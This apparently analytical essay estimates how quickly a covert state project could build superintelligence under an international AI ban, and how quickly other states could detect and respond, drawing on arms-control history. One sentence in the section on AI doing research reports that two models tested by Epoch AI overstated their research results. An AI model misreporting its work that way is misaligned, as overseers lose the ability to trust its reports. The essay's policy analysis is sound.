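A covert project with a fixed stock of hidden chips has to find out how to build superintelligence and then train the system. Anyone who knows the number of chips and the size of the training run can calculate how long the training will take. The research time is much harder to estimate, and it is usually longer than the training time.

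Breakout time also depends on how capable the permitted AI is when the project starts. Forecasters measure the gap between that AI and superintelligence in years of normal progress, the time leading developers would need without restrictions. For a halt signed today, the gap might be about three years, based on two forecasts. Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, two years away. An older model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which Astral Codex Ten described, put significantly superhuman AI within a year of AI that could do every human job. Plan A's deal begins later, when the gap is only about a year.

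### How long the training takes

In a large run, an H100 spends much of its time waiting for data from other chips. If it reaches 40 per cent of its theoretical speed at 16-bit precision, it does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The length of a run is then

*seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14).*

| Size of run | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 500,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
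| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 14 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 6 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 9.5 months | 2 months |
| 10^28 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 19 months |

Using 8-bit arithmetic could cut these times by about half. Nobody knows which row applies to superintelligence. By one reader's count, the leading company in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, used 4 × 10^28 FLOP to develop its most advanced system. That much computation would take 500,000 H100s more than six years.

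No sensible project would start an eight-year run, however, because better methods would overtake it. Suppose that a run would take *C* years today and that methods improve threefold a year. A team that waits *t* years before starting finishes after

*t + C ÷ 3^t* years.

This total is smallest when the run takes 1 ÷ ln 3 years, or about 11 months. A project with 10,000 chips that needed 10^27 FLOP would finish in eight years if it started immediately, but in less than three if it first waited two years for better methods. The final run would therefore seldom take much more than a year, as long as somebody keeps discovering better methods and the project can get them.

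### Why research takes longer

Under MIRI's halt, legal research on more efficient training would mostly stop, so a covert project would have to make its own discoveries. Small experiments would not slow it down. About two-thirds of the innovations in the sample that MIRI cites took less than 10^22 FLOP of experiments to develop. A project with 500,000 H100s could do that much computation in 50 seconds, or about 600,000 times a year.

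MIRI notes that researchers have to retest many innovations at scale before they can rely on them. If each of these tests took 10^25 FLOP, the same project could run only about 600 a year, even if it used all its chips for them.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much improvements in data and training recipes had reduced the computation needed for training. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data cut the computation needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is slower than the threefold yearly rate forecasters usually assume, but small models trained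 with public methods may not show how fast the leading companies are improving.

The result is somewhat worrying for inspectors because a single H100 can do a 10^19 FLOP run in about seven hours, so a small hidden team could do a lot of this data work. But Patel and Han warn that carefully selecting data may matter less for large models. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they stopped large runs from breaking down. A covert project could learn little about preventing such breakdowns from small experiments, and it could not recover from many failed large runs.

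A covert project would also need researchers. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and guesses that if the best 500 researchers stopped working, progress on frontier algorithms would slow to perhaps a third of its present speed. The project could hardly recruit many of those 500 without their colleagues noticing.

### A simple model of breakout time

The effect of having few chips can be put into one formula, which is an illustration and not a forecast. Let *s* be the project's share of the computing power that normally goes into AI research, and suppose that

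*research speed = s^a.*

A covert project needs 1 ÷ *s^a* years to make one year of normal progress, where *s* is its computing power as a fraction of the normal amount. The exponent *a* describes how much computing power matters. If *a* is 1, a project with half the computing power works at half the speed, and if *a* is 0, having less computing power doesn't slow it.

Plan A's scenario implies that *s* is about 0.5 per cent. Its covert project has about 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million, roughly half of which are used for AI research. A member of the AI Futures Project has also compared such a project with the leading companies just before the deal, when they would have about 30 times its computing power. That comparison is fairer if rival companies mostly repeat each other's experiments.

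| Exponent *a* | Time for one year's progress with 0.5 per cent of normal computing power | The same with one-thirtieth | With 0.5 per cent and a fivefold boost from AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41 years | 11 years | 8 years |
| 0.5 | 14 years | 5.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 0.25 | 3.8 years | 2.3 years | 9 months |

With an exponent of 0.5, a project with 0.5 per cent of normal computing power works at 7 per cent of normal speed and takes 14 years. With an exponent of 0.25, it works at 27 per cent of normal speed and takes less than four years. Nobody has measured the exponent well enough to choose between these values. If AI researchers then make the project five times faster, the shorter time falls to nine months. If other states also needed nine months to respond, they would have no time to detect the project.

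The formula leaves out several things that would slow a real project. For example, it assumes that the project has as many researchers as its legal rivals. Suppose instead that it has 250 while the leading companies have 5,000, and that the rate of progress scales with the number of researchers to the power 1 − *a*. The 14-year estimate then rises to 63 years, and the 3.8-year estimate to 36. A low exponent helps a small team much less than the table suggests, because researchers matter more when chips matter less, but it becomes dangerous once AI can replace the missing researchers.

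Normal progress also includes a growing supply of chips. One update of Davidson's model estimated that effective computing power, which combines the number of chips with the quality of the methods, had been growing about 12-fold a year. Better methods alone would have produced roughly threefold growth a year. A project that cannot add chips would need 2.3 years at normal research speed to get the same 12-fold gain from methods. On this reasoning, the 14 years become 32 and the 3.8 years become 8.5.

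Hidden chips also wear out. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion of Plan A believed that most fail after about five years of use. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed every year and the project could neither repair nor replace them, it would never finish at an exponent of 0.5. It would need to do 14 years' worth of work at its original pace, but it would slow down so quickly that it could never do more than nine. At an exponent of 0.25, wear would add only about five months to the 3.8 years.

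### Plan A's decade and the dispute over it

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculated that a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's computing power would need "somewhere north of a decade" before its AI could set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI. In the scenario's branch about a Chinese covert project, the project has less hidden computing power, about 500,000 H100-equivalents. One reader calculated from that branch that it would reach superintelligence around 2044.

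The same reader doubted this. The pause takes full effect in early 2030, and in the branch where nobody makes a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2031. The reader asked why a covert project should need more than ten years to do one year's work, especially when Plan A requires everyone else to publish their research. A member of the group answered that computing power is a key driver of progress and the project would have very little of it. He conceded that leaked algorithms could help the project, which is why the plan holds back algorithmic progress.

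In the simple model, a project with 0.5 per cent of normal computing power and an exponent of 0.5 would take fourteen years to do one year's work. This is better than it may sound, because that year would be unusually productive, with AI doing much of the research on something like 100 million chips. The exponent should also be higher than for human research, because a project with few chips can run fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments.

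The group's other estimates are consistent with this. Its rule that ten times the computing power makes a burst of AI progress five times faster implies an exponent of 0.7. With that exponent, a project with one-thirtieth of a leading company's computing power would take 11 years. These estimates come from the same forecasters, so they do not confirm each other independently. The group was still correcting the scenario's supplements in late September 2026, according to the Japanese website Timewell.

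The reader's other point, which is harder to answer, is that under Plan A, AI as good as the best human experts would be available worldwide by the mid-2030s, so a covert project would have only the last step left. In response to a similar worry, a member of the group said the project would struggle to use legal AI for forbidden research because inspectors would monitor what people asked it to do. That monitoring works for AI in audited data centres, but it would not stop a project that had stolen a model's weights and was running them on hidden chips.

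If we assume that one H100 can run one AI researcher at human speed, a tenth of the hidden stock would supply 50,000 researchers, ten times the present technical staff of the top companies. They would have to share the remaining chips for experiments, so they would not make the project ten times faster, but a lack of staff would no longer hold it back.

The group estimated a roughly 10 per cent chance that such a project would reach expert-level AI undetected before 2040. The estimate reflects both how slowly the project would move and how likely someone is to find it, and it depends on when the deal starts. A member of the group has said that covert projects would be much more worrying if governments waited until AI had automated coding. The deal in the scenario begins a year before that point.

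### Leaked methods and possible shortcuts

The help a covert project would get from leaked methods depends on how much regulators can slow legal research. One critic in the Plan A discussion imagined overworked agencies arguing about whether an Indian company had published enough detail, and doubted that such agencies could slow algorithmic progress by more than half.

If he is right, legal researchers would still reduce the computation needed for a given capability by about 1.7-fold a year, or 243-fold over ten years. A project with 0.5 per cent of normal computing power has a 200-fold shortage. Published methods alone could make up for that in slightly less than ten years, or in less than five if methods kept improving at the full threefold rate. Plan A's decade therefore seems to depend heavily on the Consortium's control of algorithms. The project would gain less if, as one participant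 in the discussion believed, most new methods worked only on very large clusters.

A halt would cut off most of this help. A member of the group imagined a covert project with 100,000 chips during a complete shutdown. By 2040 it might have improved its methods by a factor of ten or a hundred and be a few years from automating AI research, with superintelligence probably a few years after that. That gain over ten years works out at 26 to 58 per cent a year, compared with 200 per cent at the normal rate. He offered this as an objection to the shutdown, because even a slow project could end up far ahead of everybody else in a world that had given up most of its chips.

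All these estimates assume AI progress continues much as it has. A commenter on Plan A objected that a human brain needs only about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the theoretical speed of one H100. At that rate, 25 years of human life come to 8 × 10^23 operations, which is less than MIRI's limit for a single training run. Ten thousand H100s could perform that many in just over two days. If somebody discovered how to make AI learn as efficiently as a child does, even a hidden stock as small as MIRI's lowest guess would be more than enough.

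Another participant replied that large jumps that work with little computing power have been rare, and that people have long tried and failed to copy the brain. This is a good reason to think such a discovery is unlikely in any particular year, but it is less reassuring for a ban lasting several decades, especially if AI systems join the search.

### Is progress speeding up?

The threefold rate describes the past, and some evidence from 2026 suggests that the pace has changed. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use pretraining loss to compare their progress and set shared safety standards.

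METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, then analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper covers 13 OpenAI models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

OpenAI's progress matters much more for a ban if it came from better methods, which could leak or be rediscovered, than if it came from using more chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research came from using computing power more efficiently. A covert project would benefit from such efficiency gains.

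In *gw's Shortform*, a series of online comments, gw (2026) offered a more mundane explanation for the sudden drop in loss. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pre-training for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research all at once and use computing power it had been unable to use before. On this account, the drop reflects a backlog, and research itself may have gone no faster than usual. The explanation fits the dates well, and gw treated it as the default hypothesis without claiming to be certain.

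Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, and the difference came mostly from reinforcement learning. A covert project could use reinforcement learning to make a downloaded or stolen model much stronger without a new pretraining run.

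Two broader measures of capability have not shown the 2026 break from trend seen in the loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

The indices do show an earlier acceleration, around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its four metrics, a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on tasks of that kind. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* compared the two leading companies and found that each had roughly doubled its pace only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups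 came from reinforcement learning, which benefited the companies at different times. Many people credit Anthropic's to AI coding assistants, but OpenAI's came before such assistants were much use.

If that is correct, the recent gains are little evidence of how much faster AI can make research. But they show that one new training technique can double a company's pace within months. Other developers adopted this one fairly quickly, and a covert project might do the same.

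### When AI does the research

Whether a covert project could get a fivefold boost from AI depends on how well AI can do research with little human help. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

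Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, sounded more impressed a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements can both be true, because AI may do a large share of the work while the work itself becomes harder, which would keep overall progress on trend. But he was speaking in an interview and did not quantify the effect, so the October report is better evidence about speed.

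Epoch AI tested research ability more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models that had already seen the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

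In October, a government therefore could not have relied on these models to replace a missing research team. The newer models' results also suggest that a covert project would get more out of AI if it could read about others' discoveries. Both findings will probably be out of date soon. Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

In published models of AI progress, the largest effects come later, once AI can do nearly all of the research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts milestones from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that point. In Davidson's model, AI went from a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by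 economic value, to all of them in about three years. A later update again found that progress from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably be much faster than progress to human level.

After that point, the time needed depends on whether discoveries get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Suppose a covert project must double the efficiency of its methods five times to reach superintelligence, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, the project needs about seven and a half years. If all of them take equally long, it needs five. If each takes 30 per cent less time, it needs less than three, and further doublings would come ever faster. The last case is a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving AI without any additional chips. A covert project would depend on such an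 explosion more than any other developer, because it could not easily get more chips.

The September 2026 proposal for a pause modelled on the Iran deal starts from the same idea. Its author argues that getting from 80 to 100 per cent of the way to dangerous AI would be faster than getting from 60 to 80 per cent, because each new model helps to build the next. Suppose that going from 40 to 60 per cent takes 12 months, from 60 to 80 per cent takes six, and from 80 to 100 per cent takes three. A violator would then need 21 months to reach dangerous AI if the ban permitted AI 40 per cent of the way there, nine months if it permitted 60 per cent, and three months if it permitted 80 per cent.

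In this example, raising the ceiling from 60 to 80 per cent would cut the remaining breakout time by two-thirds, so a model at 80 per cent would be less safe than drafters might assume if they thought of the permitted level as a safety margin. The author thinks full recursive self-improvement is only one or two years away at the current pace, and wants any pause to leave at least two to three years of breakout time. He chose that target because he does not trust the estimate. If the true figure were a third of it, other states would still have about a year.

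### An estimate from today's models

The simple model gives very different estimates for a halt that began now. The table assumes that superintelligence is three years of normal progress away and that the world has about 22 million H100-equivalents, half of them used for research. The two hidden stocks are the low and high ends of MIRI's guess.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.25 | *a* = 0.25 with a fivefold boost from AI |
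|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 years | 17 years | 3.5 years |
| 500,000 | 14 years | 6.5 years | 1.3 years |

The long figures are probably overestimates, because nobody could keep methods from leaking or chips from improving for a century. The shortest figure is probably too low for a project that began today, because it assumes a full team of researchers, no slowdown from the lack of new chips, and more help from AI than either Google DeepMind's report or Epoch AI's test supports. It also counts some of that help twice, since the three-year gap already assumes that AI becomes steadily more useful to its developers.

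If the halt came in late 2026, breakout therefore seems more likely to take several years to a few decades than months. It would be much faster if the halt came after AI could do most AI research, or if a covert project stole a model that could. Plan A accepts both risks to gain the benefits of continued development, and it depends on control over chips and algorithms to keep the last step to superintelligence slow.

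An international authority could try to measure breakout time directly. MIRI has considered a closely supervised "shadow" project, which would use only as many chips as a covert project might have, to see how far it could get. This would replace some of the guesses about the exponent with observations, and governments would learn if breakout time was shrinking. But the authority would be doing the research that the ban exists to prevent, and its discoveries might leak. The MIRI researcher who described the idea was undecided, sometimes seeing it as ordinary security testing and sometimes as risking disaster in pursuit of a threat that might not be real.

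## How long would other states need to respond?

If a covert project would take several years to reach superintelligence, other states would have time to find it, but they could then lose that time arguing about the evidence or how to respond. The strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". Roberts (2001) quotes his argument at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé observed that Americans were mostly debating how to catch violations, although a violator's gain depends on what happens after it is caught. He argued that even under excellent inspection, a government may cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

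Iklé classified the possible reactions to a violation in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), and by 1961 he expected little from most of them. He thought people around the world would soon forget a violation. Sanctions would frighten cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and the injured state might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. The injured state could also take "restorative" measures, such as building the weapons it had given up. But a violator that expects only this risks nothing by cheating, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He therefore wanted punitive measures that would leave the violator worse off, and he warned that the states imposing them would have to accept higher military spending and more danger.

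Governments have to believe the evidence and agree on who is responsible before they react. A state could blame a hidden data centre on a private company, or place it in another country. The months governments spend on these questions count as detection time, not response time.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, is a useful test case because it was too large to hide. One of its two buildings was designed to be about 86 metres high.

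| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1979 | Soviet leaders reportedly decide to build the radar |
| 1981 or 1982 | Construction begins |
| July 1983 | American intelligence finds it |
| Late 1983 | The United States raises it in the treaty's joint commission |
| January 1984 | The United States publicly calls it "almost certainly" a violation |
| October 1987 | The Soviet Union halts construction |
| September 1989 | Gorbachev agrees to dismantle it without conditions |
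| October 1989 | His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admits the violation |
| May 1990 | Dismantling begins |

The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a formerly secret American report, compared the site with similar radars and concluded that construction had probably been under way for two to two and a half years, somewhat longer than the 18 months that critics of arms control later cited. Construction stopped more than four years after the discovery, and nearly seven years had passed when the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that demolition had begun. American analysts had expected the outside of the radar to be complete by 1986, so the Soviet Union might well have finished it before the pressure worked.

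Doubt about the violation explains little of this delay. According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), American agencies agreed from the start that the radar broke the treaty, although they disagreed about its purpose. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space and could not be judged until it was working. Soviet officials later said they had known the site was illegal but had expected Washington to treat the violation as a technicality.

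Washington was also slow to choose a penalty. President Reagan ordered a study of responses to Soviet violations in June 1985 and announced the results eleven months later. The responses mostly continued existing weapons programmes, and none was aimed at the radar. In March 1987 he called compliance an essential condition for future agreements, but in December he signed the INF Treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported in 1988 that another study of responses would be ready only a week before the presidential election, which made a major decision before the vote unlikely. Iklé had predicted that an injured party would hesitate in this way because it had other policies to protect.

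Krasnoyarsk still counts as a success, because the United States insisted that the radar be dismantled, and it eventually was. Koch and colleagues credit American persistence and Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, add that both governments understood the facts the same way and wanted further treaties. They also doubt that the radar had much military value, so the United States could wait without much risk.

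### Russia's 9M729 missile

The second case, which ended worse, involved the 9M729, a Russian ground-launched cruise missile with a range that the INF Treaty prohibited.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins secret development |
| Late 2000s | Russia begins flight tests, and by 2008 American officials see activity that worries them |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration reportedly concludes that a violation is likely |
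| 2013 | The United States raises the matter with Russia |
| January 2014 | The United States reportedly briefs its NATO allies |
| July 2014 | The United States accuses Russia publicly |
| December 2016 | Russia apparently deploys the missile |
| February 2019 | The United States gives six months' notice of withdrawal |
| August 2019 | The treaty ends |

Ambiguity mattered much more here. The INF Treaty allowed a state to test a long-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Coats said that Russia first fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could have been legal on its own, so proving a violation required knowing that the missiles were identical.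 An AI project might similarly divide forbidden work into training runs that each look permissible.

The United States seems to have had that proof, but it never showed it to Russia or the public and did not name the missile until late 2017. Russia kept asking for more information, which Coats took as an attempt to find out how the Americans knew. In July 2014, the House Armed Services Committee held a hearing named after Iklé's question, printed as *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* (2015). Congressman Jim Cooper pointed out there that revealing a violation can expose the source. Stephen Rademaker, a former senior arms control official, found it mysterious that the allies had waited more than two years for a briefing. He suspected that the Obama administration did not want to disturb its plans for further arms reductions.

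Diplomacy then took more time. The treaty's compliance commission did not discuss the missile until November 2016, a month before Russia apparently deployed it. Rademaker and another witness at the hearing had warned against leaving the treaty, because withdrawal would free Russia from its obligations while the Pentagon had no comparable missile planned. The Trump administration began research on such a missile in late 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. By the time the United States gave notice of withdrawal, Russia had several battalions armed with the 9M729. Eleven years after the first suspicions, the United States had neither stopped the violation nor fielded a missile to offset it.

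Governments sometimes hide good evidence of a violation. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, which draws on declassified American documents, finds that US leaders concealed nuclear violations when they thought the violator's progress was irreversible and would encourage other states to cheat. If an intelligence service discovered an advanced AI project late, its government might keep quiet for the same reasons and start its own project.

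### Would governments act faster over superintelligence?

Neither case was urgent. As late as 2017 the American defence secretary, James Mattis, said that the 9M729 would give Russia no significant military advantage. Governments that believed a hidden project might produce an uncontrollable AI within a year would presumably act faster. A state can act quickly once it has decided to. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, one day after the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, although Israel had clearly prepared the attack long before.

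But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and a large covert AI project would most likely belong to a nuclear power. The United States never used force over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk or Russia's 9M729 missile. Koch and colleagues compared four disputes over compliance, including those with Iraq and North Korea, and found that only the Krasnoyarsk dispute ended peacefully with the violator complying. In the other three, threats of military action were often the most effective inducement. They studied only agreements that a party had broken, so their cases cannot show how often the prospect of a response prevents cheating.

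They also found that violators usually cared more about breaking the rules than others cared about enforcing them. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's, because those violations did not threaten them. An uncontrollable AI would threaten everyone, which should make a coalition easier to assemble. But governments would have to believe this when evidence of a violation arrives, and a government that doubts the danger may prefer to keep trading with the violator.

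### What other states could do

The times below run from when governments are willing to act. They are rough judgements, because nobody has yet enforced an AI ban.

| Response | Time to take effect | Effect on chips | Effect on copied model weights | Effect on know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for inspection | One week to several months, or never if the host refuses | Inspectors can count and seal those they find | They can seal copies at the site | They can learn what the team knows |
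| Sanctions | Six months to several years | None on chips already in place | None | None |
| Cutting off chips | Days to stop legal sales, a year or more to slow a well-stocked project | Prevents growth and repairs | None | None |
| Sabotage | Days if prepared, six months to two years if not | Disables some, often temporarily | Can corrupt copies on machines that saboteurs reach | None |
| Strikes on data centres | Hours to days if prepared, weeks to months if not | Destroys those at known sites | Destroys only the copies there | Little |

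A demand for inspection is the easiest response and should usually come first. The inspection can clear an innocent suspect, but the demand gives a guilty one warning and time to move its chips or copy its model.

Sanctions work by changing a government's mind, so they are the slowest and least predictable response. They sometimes help. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions played an important part in getting North Korea's leaders to make the decisions the United States wanted. But a government that expects superintelligence within a year may think it can endure any sanctions until then.

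Cutting off chips has a more direct effect, but a covert project would have collected most of its chips before anybody noticed. If a fifth of them failed each year, the project would still have about half after three years of an embargo. That would seriously hurt a project with a decade of research ahead of it, but would hardly affect one in its last few months.

Sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or damaging the power supply or cooling, could stop a project sooner. The time needed varies widely because saboteurs need access. An agency that already has access to a data centre might act in days, but one that has just learned of an isolated underground site might have to recruit an insider or tamper with equipment before delivery. The project might also notice the damage and restart from a saved copy, losing only weeks.

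Strikes destroy chips more reliably, but they have to destroy most of them to cause a long delay. Suppose a strike destroys half of a project's chips when six months of training remain, and the project has kept a copy of the partly trained model elsewhere. The remaining training would then take 12 months, a delay of six. If the strike destroyed nine-tenths of the chips, the remaining training would take five years.

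A copy of the model is easy to keep, because a trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. No response in the table can guarantee the destruction of every copy or make researchers forget what they have learned. At most, other states can reliably take away the chips needed to run or improve the model and keep the project from replacing them. A successful strike would therefore have to lead to years of monitoring, but the attacks on Iran show that a strike can easily end inspections instead.

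Response time probably depends more on preparation than on which response states choose. Suppose the parties have agreed on the steps in advance. They give the suspect five days to answer an inquiry, two weeks to admit inspectors and two more to shut the site down, and then need one week for sabotage or a strike. The whole response takes about six weeks. If they first had to negotiate sanctions, wait for them to fail and then plan an attack, it could easily take 18 months. For the hypothetical 24-month project, the warning window would be almost 23 months with the six-week response but only six months with the slower one.

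Koch and colleagues recommend that governments decide how they would respond to a violation before one happens. They admit this is awkward, since a government may not want others to know it is planning for a partner to cheat. But publishing the plan would also help deter cheating. Governments can also prepare their evidence by relying where possible on inspectors' records and commercial satellite images, which they can show to others without exposing a spy.

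### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes relying on the threat of sabotage even without a ban. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers each hold back because the other could retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would not make a bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres.

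Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because data centres are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they want governments to communicate clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some transparency into them. If MAIM worked, rivals could respond quickly, since they would have their means of attack ready and would have announced when they would use them.

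A state that wants to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project must act before the project succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation can wait until after an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals may not recognise the moment to act. Chips and data centres are easy to count but may be poor guides to progress. DeepSeek's R1 model, which relied partly on better algorithms, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough could also come faster than spies can report it, and they would need to watch many laboratories at once. The spying could raise tensions, particularly if each side used it to steal the other's methods.

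These uncertainties could make both sides more aggressive. A government that thinks its rival may be close to superintelligence can wait for better information and risk losing everything, or it can attack what turns out to be an ordinary cloud service and perhaps start a war. Each side also has a reason to attack first if it expects the other to attack on weak evidence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates part of this objection. It calls on states to find ways of telling dangerous projects from ordinary AI services and expresses hope that AI will eventually help with verification. AI Frontiers doubts that such tools will arrive in time, but still considers MAIM a useful starting point and recommends tracking more indicators and setting clear thresholds for action.

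A ban would answer more of the objection than either article's proposals do. Rivals would no longer have to judge how close a project was to superintelligence, because a large undeclared cluster would already be a violation. They could act on that evidence months or years before the last dangerous step. MAIM could shorten their response, but they would still have to find the cluster before they could sabotage it. MAIM therefore seems better suited to a large, visible project than to a small hidden one.

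### When a state breaks out openly

In an overt breakout, other states know at once who is responsible and usually where the chips are, so the outcome depends mainly on how fast they respond. They may not be quick. Adolf Hitler openly rejected the military limits of the Versailles Treaty in March 1935, but Britain and France did not go to war with Germany until September 1939. Koch and colleagues write that he exaggerated German strength in the meantime to discourage them from acting, and think that early military action might have worked, at least in keeping the Rhineland demilitarised. A government racing for superintelligence might likewise exaggerate its progress, although that could also provoke the attack it feared.

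Many treaties let a party leave legally. The United States gave the required six months' notice before it left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and did the same before leaving the INF Treaty. In an AI ban, a notice period would help only if the departing state kept its chips under inspection until the period ended. Otherwise it could spend the period preparing, and other states would have to decide whether to attack a government that had not yet broken any rule.

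An open violator could also use chips that the ban had allowed it to keep. Suppose a government seized a quarter of the 22 million H100-equivalents that existed in late 2025 and used them all for research. In the simple model with an exponent of 0.5, it would need 4.2 years to make three years of normal progress, compared with 14 years for a covert project with 500,000 chips. If superintelligence were one year of normal progress away, and AI made research five times faster, the government would need less than four months. The six-week response would still be quick enough, but the assumed nine-month response would not.

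To respond that quickly, other states would need weapons or remote shut-off devices ready before the breakout, and leaders willing to use them almost immediately. If the violator had nuclear weapons, those leaders would have to weigh the danger of its project against the danger of nuclear war, possibly within days. No state has ever bombed a nuclear power's main industrial sites to enforce a treaty, so a government planning a breakout might reasonably bet that none would.

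## How confident must detection be when one miss could be decisive?

Other states can stop only the projects they find in time, however fast they respond. Any verification system will miss some, so governments considering a ban would have to decide what chance of a miss to accept. That depends on how much risk they will tolerate, how tempting it is to cheat and how many false alarms they can accept. A simple calculation can represent each of these. The inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them, and "detection" always means detection within the warning window.

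### A risk budget

Safety engineers judge a nuclear power station by how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. As Krass noted in *Verification* (1985), analysts have applied the same method to arms control. If one hidden superintelligence would be a disaster whoever built it, only the probability matters. Three things have to happen: a government attempts a covert project, other states miss it, and the project succeeds. So

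*risk = chance of an attempt × chance of a miss × chance that an undetected attempt succeeds.*

The tolerable chance of a miss is therefore the accepted risk divided by the other two chances multiplied together.

Suppose governments will accept a 1 per cent risk over the whole life of the ban. They see a 20 per cent chance that somebody will try, and a 50 per cent chance that an undetected attempt will succeed. Without detection the risk would be 10 per cent, so they can miss at most one attempt in ten, which requires a 90 per cent chance of detection. More cautious governments might accept a risk of only 0.1 per cent, and put the chance of an attempt at 50 per cent and the chance of success if undetected at 80 per cent. They could miss only one attempt in 400, which requires a 99.75 per cent chance of detection.

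A longer ban needs a higher detection rate to keep the total risk the same. If the 20 per cent chance of an attempt applied to each decade, a 30-year ban would need about 97 per cent detection to keep the total risk at 1 per cent. MIRI thinks a halt might have to last 30 years.

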